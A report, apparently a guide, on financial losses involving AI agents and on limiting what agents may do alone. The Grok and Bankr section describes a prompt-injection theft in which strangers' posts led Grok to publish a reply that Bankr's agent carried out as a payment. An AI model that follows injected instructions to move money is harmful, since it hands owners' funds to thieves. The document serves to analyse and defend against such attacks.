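Knight could at least sell the shares it had bought by mistake. It lost about 7% of the $6.65 billion, but that loss still caused serious problems with the capital that a broker must hold. In July 2013, its parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO. Three months later, the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first case under the Market Access Rule.

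Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes. It fixed that desk's system without asking whether other systems could also send bad orders. The SEC criticised this narrow response, and the same criticism applies to someone who responds to an AI agent's mistake only by adding a line to its prompt.

### Lobstar Wilde, 2026

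In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger on X about $300 of a token but sent its entire holding of about 52.4 million tokens. Nik Pash, the OpenAI employee who made the agent, describes the incident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash.

Pash had given the agent a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, as well as access to trading services and its own X account. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he told it to make no mistakes, but such an instruction can't block a transaction. Strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR and gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply. Whenever someone begged for money, the agent would buy a few hundred dollars of LOBSTAR and send it to them with a mocking comment.

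The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that stored the agent's personality and notes in files. The agent's knowledge of recent events existed only in the running conversation. Before OpenClaw summarises a conversation that has grown too long, it prompts the model to save anything important to a file. This time the conversation crashed because a tool name was longer than 200 characters, and the saving step never ran. Pash started a new conversation and told the agent to read its old messages. From these, the agent picked up its habit of giving money to beggars but not the fact that it already owned 5% of all LOBSTAR.

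A user then asked for 4 SOL, worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR and checked its balance only after the purchase. It treated the whole balance as the amount it had just bought, and sent all of it.

HodlFM (2026) reports a different explanation from an X user called Branch, who suggested that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but got the decimal places wrong and sent a thousand times too many. Pash's explanation is more convincing. If Branch were right, the mistaken amount would have matched the wallet's entire balance by a strange coincidence. The 52,439 tokens were also worth about $440 at the price quoted at the time, noticeably more than 4 SOL. Still, the ledger records only how many tokens moved, and Pash's explanation rests on logs that he controls. Some users suspected a publicity stunt, but HodlFM found no public confirmation of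 this.

Pash puts the loss at $450,000, HodlFM at $441,788, and the agent's own post at $250,000. Such figures come from multiplying the number of tokens by a market price, but nobody could have sold 5% of the supply of a new joke token at that price, because each sale pushes the price down. The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, or 9% of HodlFM's figure.

That $40,000 is a better estimate of what Pash could have raised in a quick sale. He had paid nothing for nearly all of the tokens, and the publicity increased the trading fees paid into the agent's wallet. By the end of the day the wallet held more than $300,000, six times his original deposit. Someone whose agent gave away $441,000 of USDC would have lost the full amount.

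Lobstar Wilde had no maximum for each transfer. Its usual gifts were a few hundred dollars, so a cap of $1,000 would have allowed them and blocked this one. Pash learned of the mistake when people started tagging him on X. None of the tokens came back, and noticing sooner would hardly have helped, because the agent made a single transfer that was final almost immediately. Knight, by contrast, made new bad trades every minute until it stopped SMARS.

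### Thefts through an agent: aixbt and Grok

Lobstar Wilde lost its tokens without an attack. In two other cases, an outsider got an agent to pay them.

The first case involved aixbt, an agent that comments on crypto markets. On 18 March 2025 it sent a thief about 55 ether, worth $106,200 according to HodlFM. The project called the wallet a "simulation wallet" and used it to build model portfolios, but it held real ether.

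The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports two explanations for the theft. The agent's maintainer, known as 0rxbt, said that someone had broken into the dashboard used to run aixbt and that nobody had manipulated the agent itself. If so, the thief used the operator's authority, and the project needed a more secure login. The Block thought the thief had probably manipulated the agent through social media posts, which would mean the project had let strangers' posts influence payments. However, it was writing on the day of the theft, before anyone had published a technical analysis.

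The maintainer was in a better position to know but also had a reason to deny that strangers could persuade the agent to send them money, since the project's token fell by more than 21% that day. Under either explanation, the wallet apparently paid out on the agent's instruction alone, so a cap on withdrawals or a second approval from outside the dashboard would have helped. The team noticed within hours and, by early afternoon in New York, had paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved its keys. Neither The Block nor HodlFM reports that any of the ether was recovered.

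The second theft involved two AI systems from different companies. Bankr carries out crypto transactions that people request in ordinary language, including in public posts on X. On 4 May 2026, its bot reported that it had sent 3 billion DRB, a little-known token, out of a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot that answers users on X. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* puts the value at $155,000 to $200,000.

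Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it and treats the account's posts as the owner's orders. This is risky for an account like Grok's, where a model replies to strangers all day. A thief used prompt injection to make Grok publish a reply that Bankr's bot accepted as an order to pay, so the thief didn't need the wallet's private key or the password to Grok's account.

BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr as saying that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet and that Bankr holds no keys, but it also says that Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer. Regardless of who held the key, Bankr's software decided which posts counted as orders, so Bankr was best placed to refuse this one. Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, said that nobody at xAI, the company behind Grok, administered the wallet. CryptoSlate notes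 that Bankr's documentation describes protective settings, such as a list of permitted payees, but nobody can switch them on for a wallet that has no administrator.

An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok, to prevent one model from passing malicious instructions to another. Bankr lost this safeguard when it rewrote the agent. Knight disabled its counter in a similar way, by moving code without testing the result. An operator who changes an agent's code or model therefore needs to check that each limit still blocks what it should.

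The bot's public announcement made the transfer visible at once, but the thief quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them. The thief later returned about 80% of the money. BeInCrypto reports that DRB's holders dispute Bankr's description of the return, saying the thief offered to give back the 80% only after they had identified him. The remaining 20%, about $35,000 at the price when the tokens moved, was still in dispute. Recovery depended on identifying the thief, which an operator can't count on.

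Bankr has since installed a stricter block on Grok's account. It also lets owners turn off transactions that start from replies on X.

### Code recommended by ChatGPT, 2024

In November 2024, a crypto trader lost about $2,500 after running code ChatGPT wrote for him. The case is unusually well documented because he published the whole conversation. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba et al., 2025) reconstructs the loss from that conversation and his posts on X.

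The trader asked for a script to buy a token on the Solana blockchain. ChatGPT's first attempt was for the wrong blockchain, and its second was harmless but generic. He then specified that the script had to buy from Pump.fun, a popular trading site. Pump.fun had no official service that let programs trade, so scammers had set up fake ones. The next script ChatGPT wrote connected to one of these fake services and sent it the trader's private key.

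The code had errors and didn't run at first. The trader went back to ChatGPT several times to fix them, and each time he could have noticed where the key was going. heise online's *ChatGPT* reports that, by his own account, he was in a hurry and used his main wallet. A thief emptied it within 30 minutes. The trader reported the conversation to OpenAI and the fraudulent code to GitHub, a code-sharing site, which removed it. Nothing suggests he recovered any money.

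In this case the model had no authority. The trader gave the code access to everything in the wallet by pasting in the key that controlled it. He read and repaired the code, but he was only checking whether it worked. Careful institutions also approve bad transactions, as Citigroup did with a mistyped share order in 2022 and the crypto exchange Bybit did in the theft of 2025. A separate wallet containing $50 would have limited the trader's loss to that amount.

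People disagree about where ChatGPT got the fraudulent address. In CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*, Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, blames the model's training data. An editor's note on the article suggests the address came from a live web search. If it did, better filtering of search results might be enough, but a model can reproduce an address from its training data even without web access.

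Chen and colleagues tested whether models produce such addresses without a search. They took known scam sites, used language models to turn each site's content into an ordinary programming request, and gave the requests to four models from 2024. On average, 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a malicious address. The researchers then selected 1,377 requests for which all four models had produced malicious code and gave them to seven models from 2025. These models produced malicious code for between 12.9% and 47.3% of the requests.

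Neither percentage describes everyday programming, because the requests all started from scam sites and the second set contained only those that had already worked four times. Newer models may also do better. But the experiment shows that the trader's loss was not a fluke and that a model can recommend a thief's service even when nobody is attacking the model. Chen and colleagues found that widely used filters offered little protection, and they recommend checking every web address in generated code against lists of known scams.

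### How to test whether AI caused a loss

Many stories about AI losing money come from someone's guess on social media, which news sites then repeat. Four checks help to separate the guesses from the evidence:

1. **Confirm the loss.** Look for a transaction on a public ledger, a statement from the operator or an official record. Without any of these, leave the story out.
2. **Find what the model produced.** This might be a chat log, a tool call or a change to a program. A description of it by someone who never saw it is much weaker.
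3. **Ask whether the money would have stayed if the model had done its part correctly.** If a thief with a stolen key would have succeeded anyway, the AI didn't cause the loss.
4. **Ask how the person blaming or excusing the AI knows, and what they stand to gain.** An operator may prefer to blame a model, a thief or a user, depending on who would otherwise have to pay.

A loss at Moonwell, a lending program on a blockchain, shows why the second and third checks matter. The case resembles that of the hypothetical lender whose borrowers lost collateral after a false news story, except that Moonwell's mistake was in a price. Moonwell accepts cbETH, a token worth about 1.12 ether, as collateral. Calculating its dollar price requires multiplying 1.12 by the dollar price of ether, but an update that took effect on 15 February 2026 left out the multiplication. Rekt's *Moonwell* explains that the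 program then valued cbETH at $1.12 when it was trading at about $2,200.

Bots could now repay about a dollar of a borrower's debt and take a token worth $2,200, and they started at once. Moonwell's risk manager noticed within four minutes and almost completely stopped new borrowing of cbETH. But the bots kept taking collateral because correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together lasted five days.

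Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in unpaid loans. The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026) also reports that 181 borrowers lost $2.68 million. Adding the two figures would probably count some money twice. Suppose a borrower owes $1,500 against one cbETH worth $2,200, and a bot repays $1 and takes the token. The compensation plan counts the $2,199 difference as the borrower's loss. But if the borrower never repays the remaining $1,499, they keep that money, and it is also counted in the unpaid loans. The plan proposed paying about $310,000 immediately and the rest from future revenue within a year, subject to a vote.

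The loss therefore easily passes the first check, but the claim that AI caused it rests on one line in the record of the code change, crediting Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an AI-generated incident database entry, treats that line as proof that Claude co-wrote the faulty code.

Rekt's list of Claude's contributions doesn't include the missing multiplication. The contributions were small repairs, including a test that a price is greater than zero, which a price of $1.12 passes. Rekt still concludes that the AI made the error, which goes further than its evidence. Claude may also have written the faulty setting, since a co-author credit doesn't show who wrote which line. The record does establish that Claude failed to catch the mistake, as did GitHub's AI reviewer, the human reviewers and the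 voters, 99.1% of whom approved the update.

Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the security auditor who first blamed Claude later conceded that an experienced human programmer could have made the same mistake. It is fair to say that AI helped with an update that contained a costly error. Moonwell had already lost almost $3.7 million to another wrong price in November 2025, and neither account of that loss involves AI. In both incidents, Moonwell had no automatic check that a price was anywhere near the market price.

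The other cases pass the test to different degrees. The ChatGPT loss passes most clearly because the conversation is public and contains the fraudulent code. The Grok case is also strong, since Bankr described the exploit, the transfer is on a public ledger, and the thief had no other apparent way to give the order. For Lobstar Wilde, the transfer is certain, but the explanation depends on Pash's account. Summaries can distort even a well-documented case. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) says that the agent misinterpreted the request for a donation. According to Pash, it understood the request but misread its own balance.

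The aixbt theft is a doubtful example of AI error. If the maintainer's version is correct, the agent followed instructions from its control panel, as it was supposed to, and a fixed-rule program would also have paid the thief.

A company that sells an AI product can also suffer an ordinary theft, as later reports about Bankr illustrate. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reports that an attacker got into 14 wallets, after which Bankr halted transactions and promised to reimburse the owners in full. Bankr was still investigating, and we can't infer how the attacker got in from the fact that its product is an AI agent.

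Some websites also blame AI agents for much larger losses at the crypto projects Kelp DAO, Step Finance and Drift. Value the Markets' *Mantle Proposes ETH Credit Facility to Support Aave DAO Recovery* explains the Kelp DAO loss without AI: attackers exploited a badly configured check on a bridge, a system that moves tokens between blockchains, and created more than 116,000 tokens. Anyone who blames an AI agent for any of these losses should be able to identify the agent's output and the transaction it led to.

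### Which control would have stopped each loss

The controls in this table would have prevented or reduced the losses that occurred, but a determined thief might have found a way around some of them.

| Case | Loss | Part played by AI | Money recovered | Control that would have stopped or reduced the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Over $460 million | None | Knight closed the positions; the loss is what remained | An automatic stop when the orders leaving the router exceed those entering it |
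| ChatGPT's code, November 2024 | About $2,500 | Wrote code that sent the private key to a thief | None reported | A separate test wallet with very little money in it |
| aixbt, March 2025 | About $106,000 | Disputed; it may only have obeyed a stolen dashboard | None reported | A second approval, from outside the dashboard, for withdrawals |
| Moonwell, February 2026 | $1.78 million in unpaid loans; $2.68 million claimed for borrowers, probably overlapping | Helped with the update; not shown to have written the error | Compensation proposed | A check that rejects prices far from the market |
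| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | About $441,000 quoted; about $40,000 when sold | Misread its balance and sent everything | None of the tokens; later fees exceeded the sale value | A maximum for each transfer, enforced by the wallet |
| Grok and Bankr, May 2026 | $150,000 to $200,000 | Grok published the order and Bankr's agent carried it out | About 80% | A list of permitted payees, or the block on Grok's replies that Bankr had dropped |

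## Deciding which actions the AI may take alone

Lobstar Wilde could send away its entire balance because nobody had separated the small gifts it could safely make alone from transfers of every other size. An owner can draw such lines before giving an agent any credentials, by putting each action into one of four classes:

- Read only: the agent looks things up and changes nothing.
- Draft for approval: the agent prepares a transaction, and a person accepts or refuses it.
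- Act within bounds: the agent transacts alone, up to limits the owner has set.
- Never: the agent has no access to the action, and the owner does it somewhere else.

### A procedure for sorting actions

1. List every action that the agent's credentials allow.
2. Put an action under "read only" if it changes no order, balance or setting.
3. Put it under "never" if it changes the agent's own permissions, or if one mistake could cost more than the owner can afford to lose.
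4. Put it under "draft for approval" if the payee or the asset is new.
5. For each remaining action, estimate the most the agent could lose before anyone noticed. Multiply the loss per action by the number of actions per hour and by the hours until someone would notice.
6. If the result is within the amount the owner has set aside for mistakes, put the action under "act within bounds". If it isn't, make the transactions smaller, slow the agent down or arrange an earlier alert. If none of these is practical, the action goes under "draft for approval".

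Reversibility affects the loss per action in step 5. For an irreversible payment, the loss is the full amount, but for a share purchase it is only the trading cost and any fall in price. An agent can therefore make irreversible payments alone if they are small enough. For example, the crypto exchange Binance limits x402 payments from its agent wallet to $20 a day, according to the technology site tbreak.

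| Action | Loss if the agent gets it wrong | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a price or a balance | None directly | Read only |
| Buy $200 of a share on the owner's list | Trading cost plus any fall in price | Act within bounds |
| Pay five cents to a data service the owner already uses | Five cents | Act within bounds |
| Buy a token the owner has never held | Possibly the whole amount, if nobody will buy it back | Draft for approval |
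| Pay $200 to a new address | $200 | Draft for approval |
| Withdraw to an outside account | Possibly the whole balance | Never |
| Raise its own daily limit | Whatever the new limit allows | Never |

The list of tools that a platform gives an agent is a good place to start. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten. Eight look something up or simulate an order, and the other two place and cancel orders. Cancelling a stop-loss, an order that sells a stock automatically when its price falls to a set level, should wait for approval because it removes the owner's protection, even though the agent can place the order again.

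Letting an agent read account data also carries some risk. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an outside agent can trade in only one account but can see the account numbers, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. If the agent also reads web pages written by strangers, a prompt injection on one of those pages could get it to reveal this data.

Robinhood plans to add more tools, so the owner has to repeat the sorting from time to time. A new tool should count as "never" until the owner has sorted it. The crypto exchange Kraken similarly leaves trading out of its default set of tools and marks order placement, withdrawals and transfers as "dangerous".

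### What the platforms chose in 2026

Platforms that opened customer accounts to agents in 2026 set different limits on what an agent may do alone. The settings in this table come from the companies' own documentation: Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, Scalable Capital's *Agentic Investing*, Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* and its overview for outside agents, and Binance's guide to its MCP server.

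| Platform | Approval of each order | Money the agent can use | Other restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers, standard connection | Required, on the broker's own screens | The customer's account | The agent only drafts orders |
| Interactive Brokers, autonomous trading | Not required | Cash the customer moves into a separate "AI Partition" | Stocks and stock options only; no borrowing, short selling or penny stocks |
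| Scalable Capital | Required, in its app | The customer's account | No payments; the customer can restrict the agent to reading |
| Robinhood, its own agents | On by default; the customer can turn it off | A separate account | Limits that the customer sets |
| Robinhood, outside agents | Depends on what the customer tells the agent | A separate account | Trades in that account only |
| Binance | The agent asks in the chat before each order | A sub-account that the customer funds | No withdrawals; borrowing and futures are available if the customer permits them |

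Interactive Brokers started with the strictest arrangement. When it connected Claude to customer accounts on 1 June, it sent every order the agent drafted to a review tab (Chmiel, 2026, *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*). Under the broker's terms, customers are responsible for every order from their account, which is a good reason for them to see each one first. On 21 October, however, Interactive Brokers (2026) introduced autonomous trading. One of its sample instructions is to close any position that falls 15% below what the customer paid. An agent that had to wait for approval might do that hours too late.

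Scalable Capital, a German bank with more than a million customers, requires approval partly for legal reasons. Customers receive cost information before every trade and must explicitly confirm it, whether or not an agent prepared the order (Scalable Capital, 2026). Its co-chief executive, Erik Podzuweit, also thinks many people are hesitant to let ChatGPT manage their portfolio. In PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants*, he calls the launch a "first step".

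Scalable allows deposits and withdrawals only through its website and app, so an agent manipulated by a thief might make bad trades but couldn't send the thief the cash. This was the only restriction the industry agreed on. Chmiel reports on a study of ten brokers and trading platforms that connected agents between January and June, none of which let an agent deposit, withdraw or move client money.

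Robinhood gives customers more choice. Its executives told Roberts that agents and financial data would give ordinary investors tools comparable to those on Wall Street. An agent that trades overnight can't wait for a sleeping customer to approve each trade. The separate account keeps the rest of the customer's savings out of the agent's reach. Approval is a weaker safeguard for outside agents because the customer's instructions determine whether they ask for it. Robinhood warns that agents can be difficult to stop in real time.

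Binance limits an agent mainly by how much money the customer puts into the sub-account. According to tbreak, it sets no separate cap on exchange trading. The agent's reasoning happens in the customer's chosen AI app, so Binance can't see why the agent placed an order or tell whether the order resulted from false information or manipulation. A funding limit works even when nobody can judge the trade. Jeff Li, a vice president of product at Binance, says the company put the control at the account level to protect users' funds.

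Limiting the agent to a sub-account works less well with borrowed money, since a modest price move can then wipe out everything in the account. Bybit, a Binance competitor, lets customers cap the agent's borrowing as well as its assets and transfers. Binance's confirmation step also seems to depend on the agent, which restates the order in the chat and waits for the customer to say yes. Binance's guide doesn't describe a second confirmation on the company's own site.

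Interactive Brokers' separate partition has a gap that customers could easily overlook. The broker warns that linking an AI provider, "including browser-based and similar agents", gives it full control of the account without limits. This seems to contradict the description of the partition, but the warning is most likely about agents that operate the website through the customer's own login, where the partition wouldn't confine them.

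### How much an agent can do between two checks

Suppose an agent has $5,000 and may place one $200 order a minute, and its owner checks on it every eight hours. One order a minute is realistic, since Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested its agent before release, allowed automations to run that often.

If the agent only buys, it runs out of cash after 25 orders. If it alternates between buying and selling, it can continue for the full eight hours:

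- 8 hours × 60 orders an hour = 480 orders
- 480 orders × $200 = $96,000 of turnover
- $96,000 × 0.3% = $288 in trading costs

The 0.3% represents fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. Every order complies with the $200 limit, yet the agent loses 5.8% of the account even if prices don't move. The US stock market's regular session lasts only six and a half hours, which would reduce the cost to $234. Crypto markets never close, so if the owner missed a full day of checks, the cost would be $864, and at that rate the account would be empty in less than six days.

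Adding a daily cap of $1,000 on purchases limits the agent to five purchases a day. If it sells each one the same day, that makes ten orders, $2,000 of turnover and $6 in costs. The cap excludes sales because an agent that had reached a sales cap couldn't get out of a falling stock.

The cap's effect also depends on how the software counts trades. If the cap resets at midnight, the agent can buy $1,000 of shares just before and another $1,000 just after, all between two of the owner's checks. A cap on the total in any 24-hour period prevents this. A cap on the net amount (purchases minus sales) would not limit constant buying and selling, because the purchases and sales roughly cancel out.

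Even a well-designed daily cap doesn't limit the loss from falling prices. An agent that buys $1,000 of shares a day and never sells will have invested the whole $5,000 after five days, and a 10% fall then costs $500. The owner needs a separate limit on how much the agent may hold.

Payments are simpler and more dangerous. If the same agent sent $200 a minute to a wrong address, it would empty the account in 25 minutes. A daily cap on payments is also the maximum daily loss, so a $1,000 cap would limit the loss to $1,000 a day. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls*, a guide from a company that sells wallet software, warns that keeping too much money in the wallet or permitting too many payees can lead to permanent losses.

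The likely loss from a trade can be far below a cap on trades, because the owner can resell the shares, but the possible loss can be well above it. If a $5,000 account borrows $45,000 to hold $50,000 of stock, a 10% fall wipes out the account. If the price falls further before the broker can sell, the owner may owe money. Short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less, has no maximum loss because a share price can rise without limit. The owner should therefore limit borrowing and total holdings, and restrict trades to a list of permitted assets. Without that list, the AI could buy a worthless token from the thief who created it, which is little different from paying the thief.

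### How AI models trade when left alone

When Scalable opened its platform, Hong (2026), in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*, drew attention to a study that found AI models took far too much risk. The study, *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) by the investment firm Elm Wealth, used a game in which the player sees a *Wall Street Journal* front page a day early, with any mention of market moves removed, and bets on US stocks and government bonds. The player can bet on a rise or a fall and can borrow to bet more. The game covers 15 trading days, one from each year from 2008 to 2022.

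Four models each played ten times with an imaginary $1 million. Elm told them to act as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor whose entire financial wealth was at stake. Their stock positions averaged 7 to 12 times their wealth. The US stock market has moved by more than 9% in a day seven times since 2000, and an investor with a position of 11 times their wealth would lose practically everything if a move of that size went against them.

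Elm also tested stronger versions of three models, then had models read its book on how much to invest. The table shows the average stock position, as a multiple of wealth, and the average final wealth.

| Model | Standard version | Stronger version | After reading the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10.8×, $2.59 million | 5.2×, $3.34 million | 1.7×, $1.37 million |
| ChatGPT | 6.9×, $1.47 million | 6.1×, $2.76 million | 1.1×, $1.20 million |
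| Gemini | 11.7×, $0.49 million | 14.6×, $0.53 million | 3.3×, $1.30 million |
| Grok | 11.9×, $0.97 million | Not available | 2.2×, $1.12 million (standard version) |

Claude and ChatGPT made money because they often guessed the direction correctly, but Elm judged the models by whether their bets suited the investor they were supposed to represent. It used the Merton share, a rule that sets the right daily volatility as the Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility) divided by the investor's risk aversion. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.3, about what Claude achieved, and a risk aversion between 2 and 4, the rule gives a daily volatility of 7.5% to 15%. The standard models' daily volatility was roughly 20% to 40%.

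Oversized bets can lose money even when the average return is positive. The stronger version of Gemini earned an average of 8.3% a day and still lost nearly half its money. A gain of 50% followed by a loss of 50% averages zero but leaves only 75% of the original sum. Growth over time is approximately the average return minus half the variance, which for this version is 0.083 − 0.533²/2, or about −6% a day.

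All four models gave excellent answers when Elm asked them to bet on a biased coin, which calls for the same reasoning. They could apparently apply the theory, but didn't do so with stocks and bonds. Giving them the book cut their stock positions by two-thirds or more, which suggests that specific written guidance helps. However, an owner can reliably prevent borrowing by opening an account that doesn't allow it.

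The study is small, and Elm drew its 15 days from the more volatile half of trading days. Gemini, at least, played much the same way in all ten rounds, so the ten rounds provide much less evidence than ten independent trials would. The models may also have learned about those days in training. Elm told them not to use market data and monitored their reasoning for this, except Grok's. All the models it tested now have successors.

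People also compare less favorably with the models than one might expect. Elm's website players, who also used imaginary money, took combined stock and bond positions averaging 25 times their wealth when playing alone. Adding the average stock and bond positions for each standard model gives between 12 and 23 times. In an earlier experiment with real stakes, 120 finance-trained adults roughly broke even on average, and about a sixth lost everything. Five successful professional traders turned the same imaginary $1 million into an average of $2.3 million, and most sized their bets sensibly.

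Live contests avoid the problem of models remembering the past. In the first season of Alpha Arena, the startup Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade crypto without human intervention, as it describes in Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. The contest ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives these final balances:

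| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models lost about 30% of the $60,000. ForkLog notes that the contest's website showed worse figures, and Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts ChatGPT's loss at 63%. The result also depended heavily on the closing date. DeepSeek was more than $13,000 ahead at one point but finished $489 ahead.

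In a later Alpha Arena, eight models traded US technology stocks in four two-week contests, with $10,000 each per contest. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that they lost about a third of the money overall and that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. One contest involved high leverage, so the rules may explain some of the losses. Grok 4.20 did best, in the contest where models knew how their rivals were doing. It made 158 trades there, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt.

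HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, a third comparison, had less extreme results. Models traded in the live currency market for six weeks with no prescribed strategy. Qwen gained nearly 10%, GPT roughly broke even, and DeepSeek lost 15.1%. DeepSeek and Claude each made more than 1,000 trades and lost money. This is consistent with the concern about trading costs, but there were too few models to show that frequent trading caused the losses.

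The models ranked very differently from test to test. DeepSeek came second in the first Alpha Arena and last at HKU. Claude did best in Elm's game but lost money in both the crypto and the currency contests. Because the model versions and markets differed and each live test lasted only weeks, an owner can't use these results to decide which model to trust. The large losses are better evidence for limiting how much any model can borrow and trade.

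### When to widen an agent's authority

Many people who want an agent will object that having to confirm every action defeats the purpose. An owner who approved one order a minute would make 480 decisions in eight hours and might as well trade by hand. Requiring approval also stops the agent from acting while the owner sleeps, which may be when the owner most wants it to sell a falling stock. People who have to approve hundreds of routine requests are also unlikely to read each one carefully.

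These are good reasons to delegate some actions, but they don't show that a particular agent is ready. The usual answer is to widen an agent's authority only as it builds a measured record. Interactive Brokers uses a version of this approach. Before using autonomous trading, customers must either make at least ten trades over two weeks, approving each order, or pass a 12-question test. The test measures only what the customer knows, so it provides no evidence about the agent.

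Ten correct orders in a row aren't much evidence either, because the agent's true error rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of correct orders, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 in a row. Even at 1%, the once-a-minute agent would make about five mistakes in eight hours. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent and that future conditions resemble the trial, which may not be true in a market crash.

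The owner should judge the trial by counting mistakes, such as a wrong stock, a wrong amount or an order outside the instructions. Profit over a few weeks is a poor measure, as DeepSeek's fortnight in Alpha Arena illustrates. The trial doesn't have to risk any money. FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood* describes software that can fetch the owner's real portfolio, ask the model for orders and record them as skipped instead of submitting them.

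This approach is slow. At five orders a day, 300 orders take 60 trading days, and the owner may want to switch to a newer model before then. The trial record covers only the combination of model, instructions and tools that was tested, so it doesn't automatically carry over to a new model. Saving the trial inputs helps, because the owner can run them through the new model and examine every order that differs.

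An owner can start delegating before the agent has a long track record if the possible loss is small. With $50 in a separate account, no borrowing and a short list of permitted shares, the owner can lose at most $50, however badly the agent trades. The track record becomes important when the owner wants to raise the limits. But a hundred correct payments to known suppliers are weak evidence that the agent would recognise a fraudulent new payee.

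The owner can also choose to approve only some transactions. The wallet maker MetaMask offers a mode in which the agent works alone until the software flags a transaction as malicious or risky, and then waits for the owner's approval. This lets the owner focus on the transactions that need review, provided that the software flags the right ones. An unusually large payment to a legitimate address might not look malicious, so the owner should also set an amount above which the agent always needs approval.

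## Making human approval effective

An approval gate stops a bad transaction only if the approver notices the problem and refuses. People with authority, training and good reason to be careful have let through transactions that cost their companies large sums. Two of the best-documented cases, neither caused by AI, are Citigroup's mistyped order of 2022 and the 2025 theft from the crypto exchange Bybit.

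### What an approver needs

Suppose an agent pays a small company's bills, and the owner asks it to pay a $200 invoice from a regular supplier. To review the payment properly, the owner needs five things:

1. The effect in plain terms: how much money leaves, who receives it, and whether anyone can get it back.
2. The difference from what the owner asked for. If the agent has drafted a payment of $2,000, the screen should point out that this is ten times the invoice.
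3. A source of information that the AI didn't write, such as the original invoice or the bank details the company saved last year. The agent's own summary is likely to repeat the agent's mistake.
4. Enough time to compare the payment with that source.
5. The power to refuse without penalty. Employees who must explain every refusal but never an approval will soon learn to approve.

### Citigroup: 711 warnings in one window

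The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives a minute-by-minute account of the Citigroup error. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) adds details about the warnings.

On 2 May 2022, a trader in London wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. A tool the desk used to build such baskets was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system. The system had one box for the dollar value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader entered 58 million in the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to roughly $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

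The trader checked the value, but in a field that multiplied the number of units by a price from an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, that was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56, a window opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader can. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because of the missing price data. The options were "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose to override without scrolling down.

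The hard blocks removed $248 billion of orders. A final window then showed the total for the rest, about $196 billion, or nearly 3,400 times the intended amount. The trader clicked "OK". Orders began to reach the trading algorithm at 08:56:40, so the trader spent at most 40 seconds on the two windows. To read all the warnings in that time, the trader would have had to read about 18 a second.

The algorithm was designed to spread its selling over the day, and later controls suspended most of the orders. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades and paid £61.6 million in fines.

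Staff who were supposed to monitor the orders didn't catch the error. The responsible team was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't escalate 284 alerts about large orders. That desk was busy with clients asking why the market was falling. The trader discovered the mistake at 09:07 in a separate risk system, which showed that the trader's desk had sold far more than it should have. Another team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

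Both regulators put much of the blame on a missing control. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on the total value of a basket, and the same block in London would have cancelled the whole order. The FCA also criticised the warning window for mixing hard and soft blocks and for letting traders override warnings they hadn't read. A single warning that the order was more than 4,000 times the desk's $100 million soft limit for a basket would have been more useful than 711 separate warnings.

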